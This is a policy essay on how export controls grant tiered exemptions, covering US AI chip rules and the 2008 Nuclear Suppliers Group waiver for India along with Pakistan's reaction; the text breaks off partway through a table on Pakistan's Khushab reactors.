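# Tiered exemptions in AI chip export controls and how third states perceive them

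## How export controls sort countries, and what an outsider sees

An export control requires a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments control items with both peaceful and military uses, such as reactor fuel, rocket engines, the ingredients of nerve gas and, since October 2022, the data-centre processors that train and run large AI models. Suppliers rarely treat all buyers alike. One country gets an item freely, another gets it only under licence, and another gets nothing, and a country's treatment can change with politics. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from a condition they kept for others. In January 2025 the United States sorted countries into three tiers for AI chips, and four months later it announced that it would not enforce the scheme.

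Such decisions also matter to states they do not favour. A third state is one that does not supply the technology, benefit from the exemption, or serve as the main target of the controls. Saudi Arabia was in that position in July 2026, when the United States gave favoured status to the neighbouring United Arab Emirates (UAE). A third state's conclusions depend a good deal on the legal details, because these determine whether it could ever qualify for an exemption.

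### Licences, exceptions and exemptions

Export controls are national law, so each government issues its own licences even where several states agree on a common list. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Department of Commerce, is mainly responsible for licensing. Under BIS's *Part 738*, the agency keeps a Commerce Control List of the goods, software and technology it licenses. Other departments handle some items, including weapons.

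A licence requirement means that the exporter must apply for permission and wait for an answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines a licence exception in *Part 740* as a standing authorisation to export, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need a licence. The exporter certifies that the sale meets the conditions and keeps the records. One exception covers small orders whose net value is below a figure on the control list. Exceptions are convenient for the buyer but not very secure, because BIS can revise, suspend or revoke them without notice and can order the return of a shipment already under way.

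"Exemption" is the broader term, covering any release from a general export restriction, whatever its legal form. A government may drop the licence requirement or open a licence exception, and a group of suppliers may agree on a waiver. People confuse these forms. After the UAE's status changed, press reports described military goods, satellites and AI hardware as licence-free for the country. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), pointed out that the rule widened access to licence exceptions but did not remove the licence requirements.

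Suppliers can frame an exemption in four ways:

- By country name: in 2008 nuclear suppliers released India, and only India, from their usual condition of sale.
- By published criteria: that usual condition is itself a criterion, since it opens nuclear trade to states that accept full-scope safeguards, meaning international inspection of all their nuclear material.
- By quantity: under a US rule of November 2026, foreign data centres can rent out a limited amount of computing power to Chinese companies before a new licence requirement applies.
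- By approved end user: UAE government agencies and a list of named companies can receive AI chips without a licence, while other buyers in the country still need one.

These methods look quite different from outside because a state can work towards meeting a criterion, but not towards an exemption reserved for a named country such as India. Approval by end user gives the privilege to firms rather than countries, and firms may be able to apply without being able to predict the outcome. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2026), companies in the UAE apply to BIS, which weighs US national security and foreign policy interests case by case, including the applicant's record of compliance. This review is much looser than a published test. The UAE rule also combines two of the methods, since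 BIS first named the country and then listed the buyers.

### The nuclear treaty and two supplier regimes

The older exemptions grew up around the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), concluded in 1968 and in force since 1970. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return they get a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

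The NPT is openly unequal, but it binds only the states that join it, and nearly all have. India refused. In *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes*, the former diplomat Sood (2018) gives the Indian view that the treaty made five arsenals legitimate without any meaningful obligation to give them up. Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are also outside the treaty.

A supplier regime is a looser arrangement in which states that make a sensitive technology restrict its export by common rules. Seven countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 1975. The group has no founding treaty, and its guidelines are not legally binding. Each member applies them through its own licensing system. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule, a new member or an exemption. In 1992 they adopted full-scope safeguards as the condition of supply. Sood describes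 an unresolved dilemma over whether the group is a club of states with the same views on proliferation or a body that should include every state able to export nuclear equipment. The second view favoured bringing in China, which joined in 2004.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) works in much the same way. The G7 countries set it up in 1987 to restrict missiles able to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, roughly what a nuclear warhead needs. Its guidelines split goods into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets, large drones and their main subsystems, and members apply a strong presumption against selling them. Category II covers supporting equipment and materials, which members may sell once they have assurance that the use is civilian. The MTCR has no formal means of enforcing these guidelines and, as Sood notes, depends on the political will of its members.

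### One state's rules for chips

No comparable regime exists for advanced AI chips, the data-centre processors powerful enough to fall under US controls. The United States writes those controls without needing another government's consent, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 frees BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before a rule takes effect. The UAE rule, for example, was in force on the day it went on public display. A dissatisfied NSG member can block a decision, but a third state that objects to a chip rule can only lobby Washington or submit a comment, usually after the rule has taken effect.

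The United States can sort countries this way because it applies its rules to American technology used abroad. Factories in Taiwan make most of the leading AI chips, but they use American software and equipment, and the United States claims control over the chips under its foreign direct product rule. A Taiwanese-made chip on its way to Brazil can therefore need an American licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's client alert, reports that BIS kept the worldwide scope of this rule in November 2026 while formally repealing most of the three-tier scheme.

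The controls also depend on who the buyer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) makes clear that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, needs a licence wherever it operates. For a country that hosts such a company, this means American law applies to a data centre on its own soil.

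Chips are well suited to such controls. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons: large computing sites are easy to detect, sellers can physically withhold hardware (which is much harder with data or algorithms), computing power is easy to measure, and a handful of firms dominate key steps of production. I think the last reason matters most here, because unilateral control lasts only as long as those few firms remain within American reach.

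### The US country groups

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts some 200 destinations into labelled lists, called country groups, and attaches rules to the lists instead of writing separate rules for each destination. Its *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* contains all the lists.

| Group | Who is on it | What it broadly means |
|---|---|---|
| A:1 to A:4 | Most members of the regimes for conventional arms (A:1), missiles (A:2), chemical and biological items (A:3) and nuclear items (A:4) | Easier terms for some goods |
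| A:5 | Favoured partners, such as Japan and Germany | The widest licence exceptions |
| A:6 | A shorter second list of partners | Some of the same benefits |
| B | Most of the world | Ordinary exceptions, such as the one for small orders |
| D:1 to D:4 | Countries of concern over national security, nuclear, chemical and biological, or missile items | Fewer exceptions, more checks on use |
| D:5 | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | The strictest chip controls |
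| E | Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria | Very few exceptions |

A drone rule shows the difference between two of the favoured lists. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) let exporters send small commercial drones that can fly for less than an hour to most A:1 countries without a licence. Exporters can send larger cargo and crop-spraying drones to certain A:5 countries under a licence exception, but they must meet notification and reporting requirements.

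A country can be on several lists at once. Until July 2026 the UAE was in B, which made some exceptions available, and also in D:3 and D:4, which ruled out others. Joining a regime doesn't guarantee a place on the matching American list either. China, Russia and Belarus belong to the NSG, but the United States leaves all three out of A:4.

The lists are also used for purposes other than those their labels describe. By mid-2026 BIS was enforcing its licence requirement for the most powerful chips mainly on destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless they also appeared in A:5 or A:6. Exports of AI chips to a country could thus need a licence because of an old concern about missiles. A country's ties to other states can also count against it. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) downgraded Venezuela, it partly cited the country's growing dependence on states in groups D:3 and E. Any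 government with close ties to a country in those groups could see this as a warning.

### Measuring a chip

Before the groups come into play, BIS has to decide which chips count as advanced. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

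TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, so the formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2. The result usually matches the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers used.

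Nvidia lists the main version of its H100, a common data-centre chip, at 3,958 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a neural network and, according to Nvidia, doubles performance. The TPP calculation uses the speed without the shortcut, 1,979 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 15,832. With 16-bit numbers the chip runs half as fast and the TPP is the same, so a designer gains nothing under the formula by quoting speeds for shorter numbers.

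The top control category covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls into this category if its performance per square millimetre is high enough. Weaker data-centre chips can fall into a second category with lighter rules.

BIS can also use TPP to write exemptions by quantity. Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 ceiling for data centres that serve companies from China and other D:5 countries is an aggregate TPP of 12 million. That is about 758 H100s. A quantity limit can also be a share. A January notice in the Federal Register (2026) allows licensed sales of certain chips to China only up to half the volume of the same product sold for use in the United States.

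### Three questions about third states

An exemption can affect what third states infer about their own security, whether they have a reason to seek the technology elsewhere, and whether they accept the rule as legitimate. It can change one of these without changing the others. For example, a government may feel no less safe than before but still decide to build its own chips because it is tired of waiting for licences.

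A third state may infer from an exemption that a rival with better access to chips could grow stronger, or that the supplier could prove unreliable in a crisis. Good evidence of either inference would be a defence plan, a budget or a record of internal debate that links a change of policy to the exemption. A new alliance or a larger arsenal that only came after the exemption is weaker evidence, because the rivalry usually existed already.

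A proliferation incentive is a reason to acquire the capability outside the supplier's control, by building it or buying it from someone else. The evidence is mostly signed contracts with another supplier or funding for a domestic programme. A state may also hedge by keeping a second source in reserve while still buying from the first. But governments also build reactors and chip plants for jobs and prestige, so it helps to check whether the programme began before the exemption. It also helps to check whether the favoured states are spending just as heavily, in which case exclusion explains little of the spending.

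A rule is legitimate when those it binds accept it as rightful. Obedience alone does not show this, because a state with only one possible supplier will comply even with a rule it despises. Voluntary compliance is better evidence, such as when a government copies the controls into its own law without pressure, reports diversion (the passing of goods to a user or country that the supplier did not approve), or keeps to the rules after a rival supplier appears. Tolerance of smuggling is evidence that a government does not accept the rules as rightful.

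Official protests are the easiest evidence to find, but they are among the hardest to interpret. India is the clearest example. Sood recalls that in the 1970s and 1980s it condemned the export control regimes as a form of neo-colonialism that denied technology to developing countries. By 2018 it had joined three of the four main regimes and was trying to enter the last, the NSG. Its views had changed, partly because its economy had opened up and partly because it had come to fear proliferation itself. But nobody could have told from the speeches alone how much India objected to the rules and how much to its place under them.

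Protest is also an unreliable guide to what a government thinks of tiered controls, because complaining is easy and can work. The Trump administration dropped the three-tier chip rule amid complaints from industry and from American partners and allies, so a government that wants better terms has good reason to complain, whatever it thinks of the principle. Silence is no more reliable. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a downgrade in status, so a government that depends on American chips may well prefer to keep its objections private.

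## 1974 to 2008: nuclear suppliers make a rule and exempt India from it

### The 1974 test and the first guidelines

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device at Pokhran. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and the reactor's heavy water came from the United States. India had promised both countries to use their exports only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. International inspectors did not monitor the reactor. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history drawn from British archives, says this was partly because Canada agreed to the transfer before the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

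Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too. Within months he approved a plan to bring the main exporters together in private. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) shows that France was the hardest to persuade. It sold nuclear technology, it had refused to sign the NPT, and its diplomats did not want to join what would look like a cartel of nuclear "haves". Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without France. Kissinger won the French over by promising that the group would act only by consensus. The group kept that rule, so Ireland and New Zealand could have blocked the exemption for India in 2008.

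The seven founders, who also included Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union, agreed on their first guidelines in 1975. Buyers of items on a common list had to promise not to make explosives with them, to protect them from theft and to open them to IAEA inspection. Canada, Britain and the United States also wanted to require full-scope safeguards, but France refused because it considered any export rule tied to the NPT discriminatory.

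The full group stopped meeting after September 1977. Britain had learned as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, electrical devices that are common in industry but can also drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Stewart found that, without a forum for agreeing on a common control, the British had to approach other supplier governments one at a time.

### What the 1992 condition asked of buyers

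The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme brought the suppliers back together in March 1991. By then France had indicated that it would accept full-scope safeguards, and it joined the NPT the following year. The group met in Warsaw in April 1992 and made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply.

Under the 1975 guidelines, a country could buy a foreign reactor, open that one reactor to inspectors and run a home-built one with no inspection. Some suppliers, including the United States, already asked for more, but their terms varied. The 1992 condition applied to every significant new purchase by a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers, and it covered the buyer's present and future nuclear activities. A country making bombs could not accept the condition without exposing or ending that work. The only exceptions in the British record of the meeting were for safety and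 existing contracts.

Once France joined the NPT, every member of the group belonged to the treaty, so the suppliers could adopt the condition without disturbing trade with one another. The condition mainly affected India, Pakistan and Israel. It applied to India despite its arsenal because the treaty's 1967 cut-off date makes India a non-nuclear-weapon state in law.

Most NPT members had already opened all their nuclear sites to inspectors, so the condition added no new obligations for them. They valued it because it denied foreign reactors and fuel to the holdouts. Governments that had given up nuclear weapons could see that nobody else was getting both the weapons and the foreign supplies. NPT members endorsed the condition in 1995, at the conference where they extended the treaty indefinitely. Suppliers did not always follow it, and Russia's 1994 agreement to supply India with enriched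 uranium and a power plant raised doubts about how seriously Moscow took the rule.

### The bargain between Washington and New Delhi

In the July 2005 *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh*, the two leaders said they would seek to open nuclear trade with India (Bush and Singh, 2005). Bush would ask Congress to change US law and ask other suppliers to adjust their common rules. Singh would separate India's civilian nuclear sites from its military ones, put the civilian sites under IAEA inspection and sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers. India would also keep its moratorium on nuclear tests, support a treaty to end the production of bomb material, align its export controls with those of the supplier regimes, and not pass on enrichment or reprocessing technology. Both technologies are used to make reactor fuel and are also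 the two ways to produce material for a bomb.

India was already keeping several of these promises. Its separation plan, the Ministry of External Affairs' *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), listed the moratorium, the export controls and the restraint over enrichment among commitments India had already fulfilled. The separation, the inspections and the protocol were new.

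Each government also reassured its own side. The American official Nicholas Burns said that the United States was not recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns against proliferation. Ten days later Singh told the Indian parliament that nothing in the statement limited India's weapons programme.

The separation plan had to make both statements true. India had 22 thermal power reactors running or under construction, and it offered to have 14 of them under inspection by 2014, which would raise the inspected share of its thermal capacity from 19 to 65 per cent. Earlier agreements already covered six of the 14, so the plan added only eight, all Indian-built reactors of 220 megawatts each. The other eight thermal reactors stayed outside inspection, as did two fast breeder reactors, which can produce more bomb-usable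 material than they consume. In 2010, India would shut down the Canadian-supplied reactor used for the 1974 test.

Under the plan, India also decided which of its facilities were civilian, meaning irrelevant to its weapons programme, and it kept the "sole right" to classify future reactors. In return for accepting permanent inspections, it obtained American support for a fuel reserve to last the lifetime of its reactors. The Congressional Research Service (2006), which advises US lawmakers, observed that the administration appeared to be asking Congress to accept a lower level of assurance than that provided by full-scope safeguards, the standard in both American law and international practice.

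Congress changed the law in December 2006 by passing the Hyde Act, which set conditions on the trade. Trade would stop if India tested another nuclear device, unless the president intervened, and American help with fuel would cover only reasonable operating needs. The two governments concluded a cooperation agreement in July 2007, which Congress still had to approve. According to *NSG Waiver for India* (Srivastava, 2008), the agreement preserved the American right to end cooperation after a test but gave a joint body up to 12 months to consider whether the test justified doing so.

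The inspection agreement came next. The IAEA (2008) told its governing board that, at India's request, the agreement was an "umbrella" to which India could add facilities over time. Pakistan complained that the board was about to approve the agreement without knowing which facilities it covered, and India circulated a list ten days later. The length of the inspections was also in dispute. The preamble mentioned corrective measures that India might take if foreign fuel supplies stopped, and Indian officials suggested that the inspections depended on those supplies. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink* cites an IAEA source who said that a preamble created no rights or obligations and that India could not end the inspections on its own. India and the IAEA never published a common position on this. The board approved the agreement by consensus on 1 August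 2008.

### The suppliers' meetings of August and September 2008

The suppliers' 1992 condition was now the only rule keeping India out of the world market. On 6 August the United States sent the group a draft that exempted India without conditions. Before the first meeting, Squassoni (2008) pointed out in *All Eyes on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* that an earlier draft had linked supplies to India's good behaviour and that the new one did not.

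That meeting, in Vienna on 21 and 22 August, ended without a decision after members proposed more than 50 amendments. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance, and Canada and Japan reportedly backed some changes too. None of the leaked proposals was extreme. New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, said in Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008) that his country would welcome India into the NPT and the nuclear test ban treaty but had not asked it to join either. The dissenters mainly wanted to end trade if India tested a nuclear weapon, ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, require an Additional Protocol and hold some form of regular review. India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, replied that India could not accept "prescriptive conditionalities".

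The group met again on 4 September and was soon stuck. The next day Mukherjee (2008), in *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*, repeated India's commitment to a voluntary moratorium on testing, affirmed that India would not use nuclear weapons first, and promised that it would not be a source of enrichment or reprocessing technology. In *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation*, a report from Vienna for the Indian newspaper *The Hindu*, Varadarajan (2008) writes that one European diplomat called the statement the turning point of the talks. India would not let the group attach the statement to the decision, so the negotiators settled for a reference to it.

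The final text, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), allows members to sell nuclear items to India for peaceful use in inspected civilian facilities, despite the 1992 condition. It bases the exemption on seven steps that India had "voluntarily taken", most of them familiar from 2005. The dissenters' demands fared as follows.

| What the dissenters asked for | What the waiver contains |
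|---|---|
| An end to trade if India tests | A right to call a meeting if "circumstances have arisen which require consultations" |
| A ban on enrichment and reprocessing sales | A reference to existing guidelines that urge restraint |
| An Additional Protocol | A note of India's commitment to sign one |
| Regular review of India's conduct | Notice of approved sales at each plenary, and talks between the chair and India |

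India did ratify an Additional Protocol, though not until 2014, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol* (2014).

The waiver mentions testing only once, when it includes the unilateral moratorium in a list of Indian steps. It does not specify what happens if the moratorium ends. If India tested, any member could call for consultations, and the members would then act under paragraph 16 of the group's general guidelines. That paragraph names a nuclear test, Srivastava explained, but lets the members decide by consensus whether to end cooperation. A single supplier with reactors to sell could therefore prevent a common cut-off, although each government could still stop its own exports.

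New Zealand declared that it expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India conducted a nuclear test, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. These were national declarations and were not part of the exemption's text. Argentina and Brazil, which wanted to keep their own options on enrichment open, had obtained the words "without prejudice to national positions" just before the operative part. Varadarajan's Indian sources thought this phrase weakened the link between India's commitments and the exemption.

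American companies faced stricter terms because the Hyde Act still applied to them. Congress approved the bilateral agreement within a month, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. The Senate rejected an amendment restating that an Indian nuclear test would end trade, after its opponents argued that existing law already made this clear.

### Why the holdouts gave way

By Friday night, 5 September, Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and China had still not agreed to the waiver. According to *NSG lifts sanctions on India* (Varadarajan, 2008), negotiators froze the text shortly before 11.30 pm, and all four countries then said they needed instructions from their capitals. The group adopted the waiver shortly before noon the next day.

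The dissenters said publicly that India had answered their concerns. Rediff, an Indian news site, reported that Austria called Mukherjee's statement decisive. In Scoop's *Nuclear Suppliers Group approves Indian exemption* (2008), Goff wrote that the statement had met New Zealand's concerns "to a significant degree". A European diplomat told Varadarajan that his government had joined mainly because it was privately assured that no member currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing equipment, and that members would consider India's record before approving any sale. The group was also negotiating general limits on such sales, and one draft criterion would have required buyers to belong to the NPT. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* reports that the prospect of this criterion helped the United States talk others out of a ban specific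 to India.

Irish officials gave Fitzgerald a different account of the last day, published in *Ireland's 'David' succumbs to nuclear 'Goliaths'*. The Irish prime minister received a call from Gordon Brown, a letter from Nicolas Sarkozy saying that 25 of the 27 EU states supported the deal, and then a call from Bush. No one made threats, but Austrian diplomats told the Irish that three opponents were too few and too exposed, and New Zealand sent similar signals. Ireland "never considered going it alone", one source said, and officials were also thinking about future Indian investment. A senior Indian official had similarly told Varadarajan that none of the holdouts wanted to be "the last man standing". The Irish account is more convincing than the official one, because the September text met so few of the original demands.

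China's part is harder to establish. Lewis (2008), an American arms control specialist, wrote that Beijing had apparently tried to block the waiver behind the scenes, and that Bush had to approach President Hu Jintao directly to overcome this. Srivastava repeated reports that China had egged on Austria and Ireland. But an Indian official told Varadarajan that China had raised no specific objection, had only asked for time, and was the first of the four to agree. None of these accounts comes from the Chinese government, whose formal statement asked only for a balance between non-proliferation and wider access to nuclear energy.

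Consensus in Vienna was thus a poor measure of legitimacy. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand sat among the suppliers but had no reactors to sell. Like most NPT members, they had renounced nuclear weapons and had now watched a nuclear-armed country get similar access to trade. In a debate in the Oireachtas (2006), Ireland's parliament, one member had already complained that India would get the same treatment as the five recognised powers. After the vote, a diplomat described "complete silence" in the room and said that many delegations had felt pressured by the Americans.

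### Criteria or a country name

The group could have replaced its condition with a general test. In March 2007 Israel, which was also outside the NPT, gave the suppliers an unofficial paper proposing to allow trade with any non-member of the treaty that met 12 criteria. Krishnaswami (2007), in *Israel playing spoilsport to Indo-US nuclear deal?*, relayed an American press report that the paper threatened to complicate Bush's plans for India.

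The Arms Control Association's *Israel’s Nuclear Trade Proposal in the Context of the U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal* (2007) noted that one of Israel's proposed criteria required full compliance with earlier nuclear cooperation agreements. India might well have failed that criterion because it had used American supplies for its 1974 test. Other criteria raised awkward questions about India's relations with Iran. The association also criticized Israel's list for not requiring ratification of the test ban treaty or an end to the production of bomb material.

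The United States kept to an exemption for India alone and insisted that India was a unique case. Its reasons had as much to do with strategy as with India's nuclear record. *Completing the U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Agreement* (Tellis, 2023) describes the underlying premise as a belief that India's weapons did not threaten American interests and that a strong India would help to balance power in Asia. That premise was hard to express as a neutral list of criteria. A strict list risked excluding India, while a looser one would have given Israel, and perhaps Pakistan, a claim to the same terms. India wanted no conditions at all. The leading dissenters did not take up the Israeli idea either, at least in the amendments that leaked, which dealt with India's conduct and not with who else might qualify.

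This left the suppliers without a good answer to other states outside the NPT. *Why India and Not Israel?* (2008), a translated commentary published by Watching America, found no principled reason to treat the two countries differently. It noted that Israel had signed the test ban treaty and had never publicly disparaged the NPT, whereas India had not signed the test ban treaty and had disparaged the NPT openly. Even after Vienna, *NSG Membership* (Goldschmidt, 2011) proposed a criteria-based approach for all states outside the NPT.

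### The arguments in 2008

Supporters relied first on India's export record. Mukherjee called it impeccable, and India had passed a law in 2005 to tighten its controls. The best evidence came from Goff, a critic, who acknowledged that India had not been involved in spreading weapons technology to other countries. But the 1974 test broke a promise about imports, and a clean record as an exporter does not show that a country can be trusted as a buyer.

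The energy argument was weaker, at least in the short run. *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008) said the decision would support environmentally sustainable growth, and the waiver mentions India's energy needs. But nuclear energy made up only 2.8 per cent of India's power production, according to the country's separation plan, so even a rapid expansion would have started from a low base. Fifteen years later, Tellis was still urging India to clear the way for American reactor sales.

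Srivastava, then at the University of Georgia, made the most practical case. He argued that asking India to join the NPT was a "dead end" because the treaty could not admit it as a nuclear-weapon state and India would not disarm. He thought it better to separate the weapons complex from the rest of the nuclear programme and put the rest under permanent inspection. But India chose which reactors to open, based on whether inspection would harm national security. Inspectors gained access to the reactors that India could spare from its weapons programme, and the arrangement did not limit how much material it could make elsewhere.

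Opponents feared that the exemption would help India make more bombs. Two members of the US Congress, Edward Markey and Ellen Tauscher, worried that imported fuel for power stations would free India's own uranium for weapons, and that Pakistan would expand its arsenal in response. Inspecting the imported fuel cannot prevent India from using its own uranium this way, because that uranium never enters an inspected plant. Squassoni, at the Carnegie Endowment, also worried that engineers could carry know-how from civilian enrichment or reprocessing work to military plants.

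Squassoni did not insist on NPT membership. Before the vote, she proposed four conditions: no testing, no enrichment or reprocessing sales, continued compliance with the 2005 promises, and an end to producing bomb material. This largely answers Srivastava's point about the dead end, because there were options between full treaty membership and a nearly unconditional waiver. It is uncertain whether India would have accepted any of them, since it had refused a clause on testing throughout. After the vote, Squassoni wrote in *Missed Opportunity* (2008) that India had obtained many of the treaty's rights with "none of the responsibilities".

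The Arms Control Association warned in 2007 that bending the rules for one country would lead others to ask for exceptions, and that states which had renounced nuclear weapons might reconsider. Israel's paper and Pakistan's stated wish for a similar arrangement already supported the first part of the warning. Because both countries already had nuclear weapons, their requests were not evidence of whether states without them would change their minds.

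## 2008 to 2026: how other states answered the India exemption

Pakistan asked the United States for an equivalent nuclear agreement in November 2005, four months after the Bush-Singh statement and long before the suppliers voted. The United States refused. In April 2006, Pakistan's prime minister, Shaukat Aziz, warned that a "selective and discriminatory approach" would have serious consequences for security in South Asia. Pakistan objected partly because it considered the arrangement unfair and partly because, as critics in the US Congress also argued, imported fuel would free Indian uranium for bombs.

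### How imported fuel could free Indian uranium

Homi Bhabha, the founder of India's nuclear programme, had made the same claim in 1964. He told a conference that foreign nuclear material, even under full inspection, could speed up a military programme by freeing the country's own material for weapons. After the 2005 statement, K. Subrahmanyam, a former head of India's National Security Advisory Board, wrote that India should classify as many power reactors as possible as civilian, run them on imported uranium and save its own for weapons.

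In *Fissile Materials in South Asia*, four physicists from India and Pakistan worked out how much difference this could make (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006). India's power reactors that ran on domestic fuel would use about 430 tonnes of natural uranium a year at 80 per cent of capacity. CIRUS and Dhruva, the two reactors that made plutonium for weapons, needed another 35 tonnes, and an enrichment plant needed 10. Indian mines produced less than 300 tonnes. India was covering the shortfall from old stocks, which the physicists expected to run out by 2007.

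They then looked ahead to 2014, when India would have opened the last of its 14 civilian reactors to inspectors. The table uses their figures and assumes that India opens new mines at Nalgonda, in the south.

| Tonnes of uranium a year | Domestic uranium needed | Domestic supply | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 475 | Under 300 | Shortfall of more than 175 |
| After 2014, without imports | About 680 | 450 to 500 | Shortfall of 180 to 230 |
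| After 2014, with imports | About 380 | 450 to 500 | Surplus of 70 to 120 |

Imports improve the balance by about 300 tonnes, because that is how much the inspected heavy-water reactors would otherwise take from Indian mines.

The next step is to turn spare uranium into plutonium. Uranium fuel produces plutonium-239 in a reactor, but if it stays in too long, other forms of plutonium build up that make a bomb harder to design. An operator who wants weapon-grade material therefore removes the fuel after about a seventh of its normal use, and needs about seven times as much uranium. A 220-megawatt Indian reactor run this way needs 222 tonnes a year instead of about 32, and makes up to 200 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium.

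Running one reactor this way requires an extra 190 tonnes, so with a surplus of 70 to 120 tonnes India could do it only in part. Mian and colleagues estimated that India would gain 60 to 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for 12 to 20 warheads at five kilograms each. CIRUS and Dhruva together made enough for six or seven a year.

A July 2006 draft of the paper gave a more alarming estimate, that the agreement would let India increase its plutonium production from about seven warheads' worth a year to 40 or 50. Most of the increase came from a fast breeder reactor that India was building. But the physicists acknowledged in the published version that India would have kept that reactor away from inspectors even without the agreement, and they attributed only the extra plutonium from power reactors to the agreement. They also found that India would cut its uninspected output of reactor-grade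 plutonium by about 40 per cent by opening more reactors to inspection. Reactor-grade plutonium is harder to use in a bomb but still usable.

Tellis argued in *Atoms for War?* that India had enough uranium in the ground for any arsenal it was likely to want, so imports would make no real difference. The physicists agreed that the ore existed, putting India's resources at about 95,500 tonnes, but blamed the shortage on slow mine development and local opposition to mining. The disagreement was about whether India could mine uranium fast enough to fuel its power stations and expand its arsenal at the same time.

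India imported 18,843 tonnes of uranium between the financial years 2008-09 and 2024-25, according to government figures that Shah reports in *India Imports 18,843 MT Uranium for Reactors, Plans 100 GW Nuclear Power*. That averages about 1,100 tonnes a year, more than three times what Indian mines produced in 2006.

There is no sign of a matching surge in bomb material. The 2006 paper estimated that India had about 500 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium and projected that Dhruva would add 20 to 25 kilograms a year, and CIRUS another 45 in total before it closed in 2010. On those figures alone, the stock would have passed 900 kilograms by 2025. Estimates by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), published by the Stockholm institute SIPRI, put it at 730 kilograms, give or take 170. The breeder reactor, due in 2010, contributed nothing, since India did not start loading its fuel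 until March 2024.

These estimates can't settle the matter because they depend on assumptions about how India ran its reactors. IPFM's *Countries* attributes all the weapon-grade plutonium to CIRUS and Dhruva, while the Institute for Science and International Security (2015), a Washington research group, thought that some of the plutonium in India's weapons, though a smaller amount, came from power reactors. The agreement gave India the option that Pakistan feared, but outsiders have found no evidence that India used it on a large scale.

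### What Pakistan did, and when

Pakistan's fears did not depend on what India eventually did. In *Pakistan's Nuclear Future* (Sokolski, ed., 2008), Peter Lavoy, an American intelligence official, described two of them. Pakistani planners worried that India might use American targeting and intelligence technology to destroy their weapons in a preventive strike, and that it might outbuild them. In April 2006 the National Command Authority, which controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons, said that the agreement would let India produce a significant quantity of bomb material and that Pakistan would meet its own "credible minimum deterrence requirements". The statement is unusually direct evidence that an exemption affected a third state's view of its security. *Indo-US Civil Nuclear Deal* (Jaffer, 2019), written for an Islamabad institute, still argued that civilian trade was a cover for arming India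 against China.

It is harder to show that the exemption caused Pakistan's build-up. Pakistan makes its weapons plutonium in four reactors at Khushab, in Punjab. The dates below come from satellite analysis in *Pakistan begins operating third Khushab plutonium production reactor* (IPFM, 2014) and *Three Khushab Reactors Operational* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2016).

| Khushab reactor | Construction began | Operation began | What had happened by the start of construction |
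|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1986-87 | 1998 | India's 1974 test |
| Second | 2000-02 | About the end of 2009 | The 1998 tests by both countries |
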